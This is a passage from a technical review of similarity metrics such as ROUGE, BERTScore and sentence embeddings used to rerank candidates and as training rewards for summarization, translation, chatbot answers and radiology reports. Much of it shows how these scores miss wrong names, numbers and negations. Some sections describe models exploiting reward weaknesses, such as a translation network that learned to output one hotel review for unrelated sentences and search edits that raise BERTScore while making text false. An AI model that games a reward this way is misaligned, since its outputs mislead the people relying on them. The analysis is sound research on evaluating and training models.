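Training the reranker to predict ROUGE raised BERTScore more than training it to predict BERTScore and BARTScore together. The same happened with candidates generated by BART (88.47 against 88.28). This may be because BERTScore correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1 (0.86) than with BARTScore (0.68) across PEGASUS's summaries, so a reranker trained on both BERTScore and BARTScore has to compromise more. The comparison doesn't include a reranker trained on BERTScore alone, which would have tested this explanation.

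All the rerankers fell far short of always picking the best candidate. With 15 candidates from diverse beam search, the reranker trained on ROUGE gained 2.30 of the 9.74 ROUGE-1 points available and 0.30 of the 1.61 BERTScore points. It found the best candidate for 15 percent of articles, compared with about 7 percent for a random pick.

Three graduate students compared the reranker's choice with PEGASUS's top summary for 50 articles per dataset and picked the more faithful one, with the article in view. On CNN/Daily Mail, they chose the reranked summary in 49 percent of judgments (74) and the original in 32 percent (48). The p-value for this difference is about 0.02 if all the judgments are independent and about 0.2 if the three raters always agreed. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries, they chose the reranked summary in 30 percent of judgments and the original in 28 percent.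 The rerankers for XSum and for a third dataset, of Reddit posts, were trained only on ROUGE, so the ratings for those two datasets provide little evidence about choosing by BERTScore.

A reranker can replace one fact from the reference summary with another, as one printed example shows. The article reports that an English council blamed new safety rules for disrupting its litter collection, and that the Health and Safety Executive denied tightening the rules. PEGASUS's top summary included the denial. The reranker instead chose one that omitted the denial and included a sentence about the campaigner Sir Andrew Motion.

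### A reranker that filters by sentence embeddings

Sul and Choi (2023), in *Balancing Lexical and Semantic Quality in Abstractive Summarization*, objected that earlier rerankers relied too much on shared words. For 52 percent of CNN/Daily Mail test articles, the candidate with the highest ROUGE did not have the highest BERTScore. Their reranker, BalSum, learns from ROUGE and sentence-embedding similarity, not from BERTScore.

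BalSum is a bi-encoder that compares a candidate's vector with a vector for each sentence of the article, and gives the best-matching sentences the most weight. If f is the resulting score and M is ROUGE, the loss for a better candidate a and a worse one b is

L(rank) = max(0, f(b) − f(a) + λ [M(a) − M(b)])

With λ = 1, the setting for CNN/Daily Mail, candidates with ROUGE scores of 0.50 and 0.45 must be at least 0.05 apart in f, while candidates with equal ROUGE need no gap. A second loss pulls candidates toward their own article and pushes away summaries of other articles. Before computing this loss, Sul and Choi discard candidates whose sentence-embedding similarity to the reference is below 0.9, so that a summary with the right words but the wrong meaning doesn't count as a good example.

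The generator was BART for CNN/Daily Mail and PEGASUS for XSum. BRIO-Ctr is an earlier reranker trained on ROUGE.

| System | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-L | CNN/Daily Mail BERTScore | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 40.86 | 88.12 | 39.07 | 91.93 |
| BRIO-Ctr | 44.06 | 89.03 | 39.96 | 91.72 |
| BalSum | 43.49 | 89.67 | 39.09 | 91.48 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, BalSum raised BERTScore but lowered ROUGE-L by about half a point. On XSum, its BERTScore was lower than that of the generator alone, which doesn't fit the claim of a small improvement there. BalSum also had fewer candidates to choose from on XSum, with 4 per article instead of 16.

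The embedding filter contributes little to the gain, and its effect is erratic. BERTScore on CNN/Daily Mail was 89.37 without the filter, and 89.63, 89.37 and 89.67 with thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The loss that separates a candidate from summaries of other articles mostly rewards being about the right story, so a summary with a wrong name usually still scores well on it. Sul and Choi evaluated BalSum with automatic scores and a few printed examples, without human ratings of accuracy.

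### Consensus instead of a reference

Minimum Bayes risk decoding treats the other candidates as stand-ins for the missing reference. If the generator has written N candidates and u is a similarity score, such as BERTScore or the cosine between two sentence vectors, the choice is

ŷ = argmax over i of (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Minimum risk training, used in translation, also averages a score over candidates, but it compares them with a real reference and then updates the network. Choosing among candidates by embedding similarity changes only which text the user sees.

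Suppose an article reports that Keller beat Weber in a mayoral election, and the generator writes four headlines, three of which name the wrong winner. The similarities below are invented. Each average excludes the headline's similarity to itself, which would add the same amount to every score.

| Headline | with A | with B | with C | with D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Weber was elected mayor on Sunday" | – | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.920 |
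| B: "Voters elected Weber mayor on Sunday" | 0.95 | – | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.913 |
| C: "Weber won Sunday's mayoral election" | 0.93 | 0.92 | – | 0.94 | 0.930 |
| D: "Keller won Sunday's mayoral election" | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 | – | 0.897 |

Headline D, the only true one, ranks last. It differs from the false headline C in just one word, which raises C's average enough to put C first. Without D, headline A would have the highest average.

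The same arithmetic can remove an invented detail. Suppose all four headlines name Keller, but the fourth adds "after a recount", which the article never mentions. If the first three have similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92 with one another, and 0.90, 0.85 and 0.84 with the fourth, the fourth averages 0.863 and the others at least 0.897. But if there really was a recount and only one headline mentioned it, the method would discard a true detail in the same way.

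Whether consensus helps therefore depends on how often the generator makes the mistake. If it draws 15 headlines independently and names the wrong winner 30 percent of the time, the wrong name is in the majority in only 5 percent of pools. At a 70 percent error rate, that rises to 95 percent. Adding candidates moves these two results closer to 0 and 100 percent. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training language models with few labels, gives the same warning about majority votes on exact answers, since answers from one model can converge on the same error.

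### Does it improve a chatbot's answers?

Researchers first applied this method mainly to translation and summarization. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024), Wu, Fernandes and colleagues report that Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky extended it in 2022 to three tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. Wu and colleagues tried it on general instructions and compared several similarity scores on that task.

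Five Llama chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each wrote 30 answers per prompt, giving 435 distinct pairs to compare. Three scores measured the similarity of each pair: BERTScore, computed with a network that accepts about 4,000 tokens; the cosine between vectors from SFR-Embedder, a large text-embedding model; and ROUGE-1. A fourth score came from Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained as a judge, which takes the prompt and two answers and rates one answer from 1 to 5 using the other as its reference.

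GPT-4o evaluated the chosen answers on two tests. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4's answers, corrected for length, and the MT-Bench score is a rating from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in each score compared with greedy decoding.

| How the answer was chosen | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus by ROUGE-1 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| Consensus by BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
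| Consensus by SFR-Embedder | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Consensus by Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus's rating without a reference | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| Longest answer | −3.51 | −0.04 |

BERTScore was no better than ROUGE, which counts shared words. Wu and colleagues report that both helped every model, but on MT-Bench the answers chosen by BERTScore scored slightly below greedy decoding for two of the five models. The gain on AlpacaEval may have little to do with consensus. On the two Llama-2 models where they also tested other sampling methods, choosing by BERTScore gained 1.7 points, while a single answer sampled only from the model's most likely words gained 1.5.

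SFR-Embedder tended to choose longer answers, which AlpacaEval's length correction penalizes. Wu and colleagues suspect that such embedders, trained to tell different passages apart, miss fine differences between answers to the same prompt. Not all embedders have this problem. On the same two models, Nomic gained 1.60 points, while NV-Embed lost 0.50 and SFR-Embedder lost 1.45.

Comparing the two uses of Prometheus shows more about the effect of consensus itself. Rating each answer against the 29 others gained about twice as much as rating it alone. Averaging many ratings may cancel some of the judge's errors, or the judge may rate more accurately when it has another answer for comparison. But a good enough scorer can do as well without consensus. Starling, a reward model that rates single answers, gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than Prometheus did with consensus.

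Four volunteers also compared answers from the largest Llama-2 model. They preferred the answer chosen by Prometheus consensus in 18 of 60 cases, preferred the greedy answer in 10, and rated the other 32 equal. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The volunteers did not rate answers chosen by BERTScore or an embedder.

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, group the candidates' vectors and choose the candidate nearest the center of the largest group, instead of averaging similarities over all candidates. Compared with choosing a random candidate, this improved accuracy by up to 17 points in mathematics and 4 in programming, where answers can be checked. Correct answers were evidently more common than any particular wrong answer. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the method raised ROUGE-1 by about 1 point, which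 doesn't show whether the chosen summaries were more accurate.

Consensus is also harder to interpret when a prompt has several good kinds of answer. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) tried to make BERTScore more sensitive to these structural differences through further training, but the resulting scores consistently performed poorly.

### What selection cannot do

Policy gradient training can make an output that was once almost impossible the most likely one. Yan and colleagues' translation network, for example, learned to answer hundreds of unrelated sentences with the same hotel review. Selection can't do this, because it has to choose from what the generator has written. If the generator draws N independent candidates and writes a given output y with probability p(y), then

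P(y is chosen) ≤ P(y is in the pool) ≤ N p(y)

With 30 candidates, a text that the generator writes once in a million tries can be the final output at most 30 times in a million, however high its score is.

This limit is stronger for bizarre outputs than for ordinary mistakes. If 10 percent of a model's summaries contain a wrong name, 96 percent of pools of 30 include at least one such summary, so a score that preferred them could choose one almost every time. Consensus selection would rarely choose one, since it avoids outputs that differ from the majority. A reranker could, if the mistake tended to occur with something the reranker had learned to favor.

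The candidate pool also limits how much reranking can improve the output, because a reranker cannot add a fact that every candidate omits. Sul and Choi list this dependence on the pool as a limitation of BalSum.

### Training on the consensus

Once researchers train the generator on the chosen candidates, it produces a new pool, so selection is no longer limited to the original one. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use sentence embeddings to choose training examples for translation and summarization without references. A model writes 64 answers to each prompt, and a clustering step keeps the largest group of similar ones. Each remaining answer's score is its average cosine similarity to the others. The highest and lowest scorers then become the better and worse outputs in a pair for direct preference optimization.

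Without the clustering step, this procedure would pair C with D from the four mayoral headlines. Training would then make a false headline more likely and the only true one less likely. Clustering might remove D first, but then both headlines in the pair would name Weber.

On average, though, the consensus pointed in a useful direction:

| Model | German–English BLEU, before → after | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-L, before → after | CNN/Daily Mail BLEURT, before → after |
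|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 2.91 → 5.28 | 16.86 → 17.83 | 37.93 → 40.28 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16.42 → 20.19 | 16.44 → 20.69 | 33.90 → 42.61 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 20.22 → 20.76 | 20.68 → 20.72 | 45.48 → 45.53 |

The model with the best starting scores hardly improved. Some of Qwen's large gain may have come from finishing its answers properly. Answers had to appear inside a required marker, and Qwen reasoned at such length that Jiang and colleagues raised its length limit so that fewer answers were cut off. The models also trained on the test texts, though without the reference translations. On other translation datasets, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still gained 2.3 BLEU points on average, and the smallest Llama model gained 0.9.

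Jiang and colleagues trained again with the better and worse outputs swapped in every pair, a control that most work on similarity rewards lacks. The results were always worse than with the normal pairs and nearly always worse than the starting model's. The gains therefore came at least partly from the preference for the consensus, not just from additional training.

Using the same average similarity as a GRPO reward was less reliable, and performance fluctuated between runs. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to small score differences that are mostly noise, which GRPO would magnify when it divides by the standard deviation. When they replaced the exact scores with five levels, the fluctuations shrank considerably.

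Training on consensus also made the outputs more alike. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the spread of the sentence vectors fell by about 20 percent on German translation and 11 percent on news summaries, while the variety of words barely changed. The next round of voting therefore has fewer candidates that differ from the consensus, whether right or wrong.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on pairs chosen by consensus, in three rounds with 12 candidates per prompt. With Prometheus as the judge, a 13-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose from 8.24 to 15.3. Volunteers preferred the trained model's answers in 28 of 60 cases and the starting model's in 6. Training with ROUGE-1 instead of Prometheus produced no substantial gain. The researchers did not repeat the training with BERTScore, which had performed about as well as ROUGE-1 at selecting candidates.

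For questions with exact answers, training can take a model beyond the original pool of candidates. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained models to imitate the predictions they made when shown the consensus. Afterward, a model solved mathematical and scientific problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, and its majority answers became more accurate.

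*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), which also deals with exact answers, partly protects against false majorities. When a model's answers are widely scattered, the method stops rewarding the most common one and penalizes answers that are both rare and uncertain. This could prevent training on a weak consensus, but it would help less with the four mayoral headlines, three of which name the same wrong winner.

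## Do these scores notice contradictions and wrong names?

BERTScore almost always falls when the only change to a translation is a contradiction, a wrong name or a wrong number. But it falls so little that a correct paraphrase often scores lower than a false text. ROUGE and BLEU detect these errors less reliably and more often score a false text above a correct paraphrase. Even so, the few human ratings of accuracy suggest that models trained on similarity rewards don't make more false statements.

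### Two errors with good scores

Clark and colleagues say that exact word matching can matter for factual correctness. Their example is the Freddie Gray summary with the false "with pay", which the embedding measures rated highly and ROUGE-L did not. But the low ROUGE-L score came almost entirely from the rewording, because correcting "with" to "without" would have lengthened the longest common subsequence by at most one word.

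The false sentence about Priscilla Presley came from the network trained on sentence mover's similarity. In the reference, a couple who win a contest will marry in a chapel at the Westgate hotel on April 23, and Presley will make an appearance. In the network's output, Presley "will tie the knot" there. The chapel, hotel and date are correct, and only the subject is wrong. The subject is a small part of a sentence vector that averages all the words.

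Clark and colleagues call this a drawback of dropping word-level scoring. The networks trained on ROUGE-L and on the combined measure both wrote that Presley would serve as a witness, and the one trained on word mover's similarity correctly identified the couple getting married. Four summaries of one article can't establish how often each reward leads to such a mistake.

### One change at a time

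Researchers can measure the effect of an error by changing only one thing in a text. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) did this with English translations of 1,000 sentences from ten languages. They made 35 kinds of change, from a missing full stop to a replaced name, and checked whether each score was lower for the changed translation than for the unchanged one.

Karpinska and colleagues class negations, antonyms, wrong names, wrong numbers, wrong genders and missing key words as critical errors. BERTScore was lower for the translation with the critical error than for the one without it 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent for BLEU and 76.9 percent for ROUGE-2. If two outputs differ only in a name, BERTScore will therefore nearly always give the right one a higher reward. Ties probably explain part of the gap between the metrics, since they were counted as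 failures. When a word already fails to match the reference, replacing it with a wrong word often leaves an overlap score unchanged.

They also measured the size of each drop. If t is the original translation, t′ the changed one and s the score, the sensitivity is

z = [s(t) − s(t′)] / [s(t) − s(empty text)]

so a value of 0.1 means that the error costs a tenth as much as deleting the whole translation. These are values for BERTScore:

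| Change to the translation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence in lower case | 0.33 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 0.26 |
| Negation | 0.21 |
| Antonym | 0.15 |
| Wrong aspect ("is being unable" for "has been unable") | 0.099 |
| Wrong gender | 0.067 |
| Wrong number | 0.044 |

According to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), no other score in the original test reacted more strongly than this one to negations and antonyms. But putting a sentence in lower case reduces the score 7.5 times as much as a wrong number does, even though the meaning stays the same. A model that made both errors would gain far more reward from fixing its capital letters than from fixing the number. Negation may reduce the score more than a wrong number does because it usually changes several tokens, as when "recommended" becomes "didn't recommend".

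Sentence embeddings did worse on this test. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* applied it to the sentence-embedding network all-mpnet-base-v2 and found it insensitive to most of the changes. The paper attributes this to such networks not being trained to grade generated text.

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put errors into the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries for 100 articles and scored them against ten other human summaries of each article. The average BERTScore kept falling as they negated more sentences. It also kept falling as they switched more names, so that a woman who works in Boston and talks about Paris instead works in Paris and talks about Boston.

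BERTScore's F1 did not go down when Tianxing He and colleagues cut off the ends of summaries, because precision rose as recall fell. They suspect that different people's summaries of an article agree most at the beginning, so cutting the end removes the words with the worst matches. A model trained on F1 might therefore lose little or no reward by leaving out the last fact.

These tests use errors that the researchers thought of in advance. He et al. also wrote a program that tries many deletions and substitutions in a correct translation and keeps those that leave BERTScore as high as possible. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28 percent, and changing "He thinks" to "They thinks" raised it by 0.17 percent. Substitutions of numbers, pronouns and articles were especially common among the edits the program found. General rules based on these edits, such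 as switching every pronoun, did not work across the whole dataset, because a wrong pronoun raises the score only for some sentences. Reinforcement learning resembles this search because it also favors whatever raises the score.

### False copies against true paraphrases

A reward usually has to rank outputs that differ in both wording and truth. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tests whether metrics can do this. Each item has a reference, a paraphrase of it, and a copy of it with one error. A good metric should score the paraphrase higher than the copy.

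In one of their items, the reference is "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year". The false copy replaces "$100 billion" with "$814 billion", and the paraphrase replaces it with "one hundred billion dollars". ROUGE-L, an overlap score, wrongly ranks the false copy above the paraphrase. The false copy shares ten of its eleven words with the reference, in order, and scores 0.91. The paraphrase also shares ten words, but it has thirteen in all, so it scores 0.83.

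The table shows how often each score was higher for the better text. The first column repeats the results for critical errors in *DEMETR*, where the better text is the unchanged translation. The other two columns are from *MENLI* and leave out grammar and spelling errors.

| Score | Unchanged translation above changed one | Paraphrase above false copy, translation | Paraphrase above false copy, summaries |
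|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3% | 27.2% | 10.9% |
| ROUGE | 76.9% | 28.7% | 11.7% |
| MoverScore | – | 46.9% | 25.1% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| COMET | 96.2% | 67.0% | – |
| BLEURT | 98.8% | 79.8% | – |

On summaries, BERTScore ranked the paraphrase above the false copy only slightly more often than chance. ROUGE did far worse, failing to put the paraphrase first in 88 percent of cases. This is evidence against the idea that word matching protects against false statements, because a score that heavily penalizes every synonym tends to favor a false copy over a paraphrase. MoverScore's soft matching did not help, but Chen and Eger ran it on a smaller network than BERTScore, so the matching method may not be the reason. On the translation items, a network trained to detect entailment and contradiction ranked the paraphrase higher 92 percent of the time.

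Wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the hardest errors to detect. Most of the established translation scores ranked the correct paraphrase above the text with such an error in only about 29 to 70 percent of cases. One reference says that President George W. Bush believes in markets but has called for voluntary action. BERTScore gave 0.982 to a copy that refers to Bush as "she" and 0.980 to a correct paraphrase. In self-critical training, the copy with the wrong pronoun would have an advantage of 0.002 over the paraphrase.

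Chen and Eger explain why their results look much worse than those of Karpinska and colleagues. In *DEMETR*, both translations are about equally far from the reference in wording, so the ranking depends on the error. In *MENLI*, the false text stays as close as possible to the reference's wording, while the paraphrase is deliberately worded differently. The scores did worse when the paraphrase's wording was further from the reference's. When the false text contained both a wrong number and a negation, accuracy rose by an average of 28 percentage points.

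### Real translation mistakes

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found a similar contrast using real errors from translation systems. For each German sentence, they had a faulty machine translation, a human-corrected version of it, and an independent human translation.

They first used the independent translation as the reference. BERTScore ranked the corrected version above the faulty one at least 97 percent of the time for every type of error. They then used the corrected version as the reference, which gave the faulty translation the advantage of shared wording, and tested whether the independent translation would outrank it.

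| Error in the machine translation | Independent reference | Corrected version as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Untranslated word | 100.0% | 72.7% |

BLEU was right less than 13 percent of the time in the harder comparison. BERTScore was more accurate in that comparison when the faulty translation had more errors, which fits the jump in accuracy that Chen and Eger found with two errors.

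Hanna and Bojar suggest that this sensitivity to style may make BERTScore less suited to comparing several outputs of one system, as self-critical training and GRPO do. But the table seems to support the opposite conclusion. Outputs of one system often resemble one another more than they resemble the reference. The same was true of the faulty translation and its correction in the easier comparison, where BERTScore was nearly always right. The risk of a wrong ranking is greater when the samples vary a lot in wording and a false one happens to be worded much like the reference.

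### Small edits can also cost too much

A score that barely changes when a number is wrong may still drop sharply when a word is replaced with a near-synonym. Huang and Baldwin (2023) looked for such overreactions in BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*. They took 19,000 German-to-English translations and used programs to search for small edits that lowered a score by more than one standard deviation without making the text much less fluent. People then rated how well a sample of the original and edited translations kept the reference's meaning.

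One correct translation was "I don't have an oven, just a large pot". When a program changed "pot" to "casserole", the human rating fell by 0.95 standard deviations and COMET by 2.44. In 25 of the 36 tested combinations of score, year and editing method, the score fell significantly more than the human ratings did.

The ranking of the three scores depends on the measure. A method that replaces, inserts or merges words found a suitable edit for about 99 percent of translations in attacks on BERTScore or BLEURT, but for only about 21 percent in attacks on COMET. On the 2022 translations, which were the best ones, two editing methods lowered BLEURT's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2 and COMET's by more than 0.4. Huang and Baldwin think that BLEURT and COMET, which were trained on ratings from earlier years, don't generalize well to better translations. BERTScore wasn't trained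 on ratings, but it too was especially vulnerable on the 2022 data.

BERTScore's ratings could also be inconsistent. In one translation, a program inserted "good" before "Latin American ingredients". BERTScore rated the two versions as close to each other, but scored the edited version clearly lower than the original against the reference. The same method found such cases for 160 of 4,000 translations. When BERTScore is used as a reward, these overreactions add noise that can hide the small penalty for a false statement.

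### Why one wrong word costs so little

These scores can miss contradictions partly because opposites such as "cut" and "raised" tend to have similar vectors. They may miss wrong names and numbers for a related reason. Hanna and Bojar cite earlier findings that BERT represents numbers imprecisely and names unreliably, though they caution that those studies used BERT differently than BERTScore does.

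Averaging then shrinks the penalty as the text gets longer. In the earlier bank example, the wrong word lowered one token's match by 0.13. That lowers recall by 0.013 in a text of 10 tokens, but by only 0.0022 in a text of 60. Sixty tokens is a realistic length, since the human-rated summaries that Clark and colleagues used averaged 65.

The effect of harmless rewording doesn't shrink with length in this way, because a longer text has more words to reword. If a writer replaces one word in ten with a good synonym, and each synonym lowers that word's match score from 0.98 to 0.93, recall falls by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 at any length. The error lowers recall 2.6 times as much as the rewording in the 10-token text, but only 0.43 times as much in the 60-token text. With these numbers, the two effects are equal at 26 tokens, and in any longer text a copy with the error scores higher than an accurate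 paraphrase.

A single vector for the whole text can dilute the error much faster. Take a plain average of token vectors, all of length 1, in which any two different words have a cosine of 0.5. Replace one word with another whose cosine with it is 0.85. If S is the sum of the original vectors, the cosine between the two averages is

cos = 1 − (1 − 0.85) / |S|², where |S|² = n + 0.5 n(n − 1)

For 10 tokens, |S|² is 55 and the cosine falls by 0.0027. For 60 tokens, |S|² is 1,830 and the cosine falls by 0.00008. Making the text six times as long therefore makes the penalty 33 times smaller. Sentence mover's similarity, from Clark and colleagues, limits this problem by keeping a separate vector for each sentence. Trained encoders may also do better than the calculation suggests, because changing one word can alter the vectors of all the others.

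### Relevance and factual consistency

Constructed errors may not resemble the mistakes of real summarizers, so Chen and Eger also compared scores with human ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The raters judged relevance and, separately, consistency with the article. The table shows Kendall rank correlations between each system's average score and its average human rating. For measures that need references, the table uses the average over the several references available for each article.

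| Score | Compared with | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | References | 0.118 | 0.088 |
| BERTScore | References | 0.603 | 0.221 |
| MoverScore | References | 0.368 | 0.456 |
| SUPERT | Article | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| BARTScore, faithfulness version | Article | 0.662 | 0.132 |

All these values are multiples of 1/136, which fits a comparison of 17 systems, since 17 systems form 136 pairs. BERTScore therefore agreed with the raters on about 80 percent of the pairs for relevance and 61 percent for consistency. With only 17 systems, the consistency correlation of 0.221 is about 1.2 standard errors above zero, so it could easily be chance. When BERTScore is taken from the best-matching reference instead of averaged across references, its correlation with consistency drops to 0.044, while its correlation with relevance is still 0.515.

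One would expect this from a score that measures whether a summary covers the same subject as the reference, but embedding scores don't always show this pattern. MoverScore did slightly better on consistency than on relevance. That result is fragile, because with the best-matching reference its correlations were 0.103 for consistency and 0.515 for relevance.

Scores that compare the summary with the article vary in how well they check facts. SUPERT had a correlation of 0.603 with consistency, but BARTScore's faithfulness version, which also uses the article, reached only 0.132. SUPERT also succeeded only on some kinds of error. Given an article with one correct summary and one containing a real factual error, it scored the correct one higher 67 percent of the time. When Chen and Eger planted a single error in a human summary that was close to the article's wording, SUPERT scored another,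 correct human summary higher only 27 percent of the time.

### Does training on the score add false statements?

Even a small penalty can discourage a model from making an error. In the earlier example of a 60-token summary, a wrong word lowers the score by 0.0022. If differences in wording make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and two summaries are equally good apart from the error, the false one scores higher about 44 percent of the time. Because this is less than half, training over many samples would still discourage the error, though only weakly. Researchers have added rewards for correct names and for entailment to strengthen this effect.

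Errors should become more common only if they tend to accompany something the reward favors. The Presley sentence may be an example. It combines a person the reference discusses at length with the place and date of a wedding the reference also describes, so it matches two parts of the reference.

Researchers would have to train the same starting network with and without the reward, then have people count false statements in the summaries, to find out whether this happens often. The Turkish experiment came closest, and found slightly higher consistency ratings with the similarity rewards. Wan and Bansal also found higher faithfulness, but with BERTScore computed against the source. Both studies collected ratings of whole summaries, so a drop in other errors could hide a rise in one kind, such as wrong names.

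### Do readers notice?

People do notice such errors when they are given a correct text and asked about meaning. Raters in the BERTScore paper ranked the translation that said "English" instead of "German" almost last. Huang and Baldwin's raters marked down even the change from "pot" to "casserole".

In human comparisons of trained summarizers, judges have rarely both seen the article and been asked about accuracy. Clark and colleagues did not show their judges the article, and Li and colleagues did not ask theirs about accuracy. The Turkish readers saw the article and were asked about consistency, but they agreed only weakly with one another. The Freddie Gray summary had an average human rating of exactly 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and we can't tell from that whether anyone noticed the mistake about pay.

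## Do fact checks or human ratings repair a similarity reward?

Fact checks helped somewhat in the main test, on chest X-ray reports, where adding one to a BERTScore reward removed more false findings than true ones. But if the two scores are added together, a model can still offset a false finding with wording closer to the reference. The best evidence from human evaluation that accuracy improved comes from a reward based on whether the source supports the summary, without using the reference. Rewards learned from human ratings lead to summaries that people prefer, but that doesn't show the summaries are accurate.

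### Counting findings in X-ray reports

Radiology suits this question because a program can list the findings in a generated report and compare them with those in the radiologist's report. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to write reports from X-ray images, using BERTScore and two fact-based rewards.

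The entity reward extracts diseases and body parts from both reports and computes the F1 of the match. It gives credit for "pleural effusion" (fluid around a lung) even if the reference says there is none, so the entailment reward adds a network that compares the sentence containing each entity with the most similar sentence in the other report. An entity gets credit if its sentence follows from that similar sentence, or if the other report also contains the entity and the two sentences don't contradict each other.

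The loss is a weighted sum:

L = 0.01 L(next-word) + 0.495 L(BERTScore) + 0.495 L(facts)

Without a fact reward, BERTScore has a weight of 0.99. The table covers five common findings in 2,347 test reports, labeled by the CheXbert classifier. The last two columns are approximate counts calculated from precision, recall and the 2,713 findings in the references.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | True findings | False findings |
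|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 1,120 | 1,170 |
| CIDEr reward | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 1,390 | 1,390 |
| BERTScore reward | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 1,830 | 2,120 |
| BERTScore + entities | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 1,990 | 2,300 |
| BERTScore + entailment | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 1,770 | 1,750 |

Using BERTScore as the reward raised F1 by ten points by adding many more disease findings to the reports, about 700 of them true and about 950 false. An entity-matching reward added still more findings. Compared with BERTScore alone, the entailment reward removed more than 350 false findings, along with about 60 true ones. This was a real improvement, but half of the findings in the reports were still false.

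The F1 scores don't show this difference, because both fact rewards reached 56.7. They also don't show the change in how often the networks reported consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces that 157 of the references mention. The BERTScore network reported it about 276 times and was right 29 times. With the entailment reward, the network reported it far less often, about 26 times, and was right 5 times.

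The experiment did not test a fact reward without BERTScore. Adding the fact reward also halved BERTScore's weight, so some of the improvement may come from optimizing BERTScore less. On a second collection, Open-i, adding the entailment reward raised F1 only slightly, from 47.2 with BERTScore alone to 47.8.

The fact check makes mistakes too. Its entailment network classified 77.8 percent of test sentence pairs correctly. The rules that produced its training data also label a left-sided effusion and a right-sided one as neutral, not contradictory. Text that places an effusion on the wrong side can therefore still earn credit for "pleural" and "effusion".

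Two radiologists evaluated 100 cases, but they did not test the fact rewards. They read each reference and chose which of two generated reports was factually closer to it. They preferred the network trained on BERTScore alone in 36.5 percent of judgments and an older system, R2Gen, in 12 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. But R2Gen was a different network, so the new network's design could explain much of the preference. The new network already had an F1 of 44.7 with next-word training, compared with 34.6 for R2Gen. Miura and colleagues say they hoped to infer weakly from this comparison that their other versions were better too.

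### A sentence encoder trained on radiology

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, dropped BERTScore from the reward and used RadGraph, a network that extracts entities from a report, marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and links related entities. Their reward was an F1 score over the entities, their labels and whether each entity had any link. Training with it gave a five-finding F1 of 62.2, compared with 56.7 for Miura and colleagues. A stricter version, which also required the right kind of link to the right entity, reached only 51.4.

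*Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues, 2023) replaces the similarity score with a better one, based on CXR-BERT, a sentence encoder trained on medical text. Part of the encoder's training moves the vectors of two sections of the same X-ray report closer together and pushes the vectors of sections from different reports apart. The reward is the cosine between the vectors of the generated report and the radiologist's report.

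They compared it with RadGraph on the sentence "Right lower lobe opacity is worrisome for consolidation, possibly due to pneumonia":

| Changed sentence | CXR-BERT | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Wrong lobe | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Tuberculosis instead of pneumonia | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Location left out | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| A different finding altogether | −0.03 | 0.00 |

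CXR-BERT ranks the true paraphrase above both false copies, which general-purpose scores often failed to do in controlled tests of contradictions. RadGraph, the fact check, ranks the paraphrase below both. But CXR-BERT also gives a sentence with the wrong disease a higher reward than a true sentence that omits the location, so a model trained on it would earn more reward by guessing a disease than by leaving out a detail.

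Training with the CXR-BERT reward led to the highest CheXbert F1 of all the rewards that Nicolson and colleagues tried, including RadGraph and a combination of the entailment reward with BERTScore. They also used CheXbert F1 on validation data to choose which version of each network to keep. In some runs, the reports became more repetitive. No radiologist rated the reports, but one printed example shows an error that the reward barely penalizes. For the patient whose report contains the sentence about the right lower lobe, the trained network put the consolidation in the right middle lobe, a change that lowers the score by 0.08 in the table.

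### Adding scores or setting a threshold

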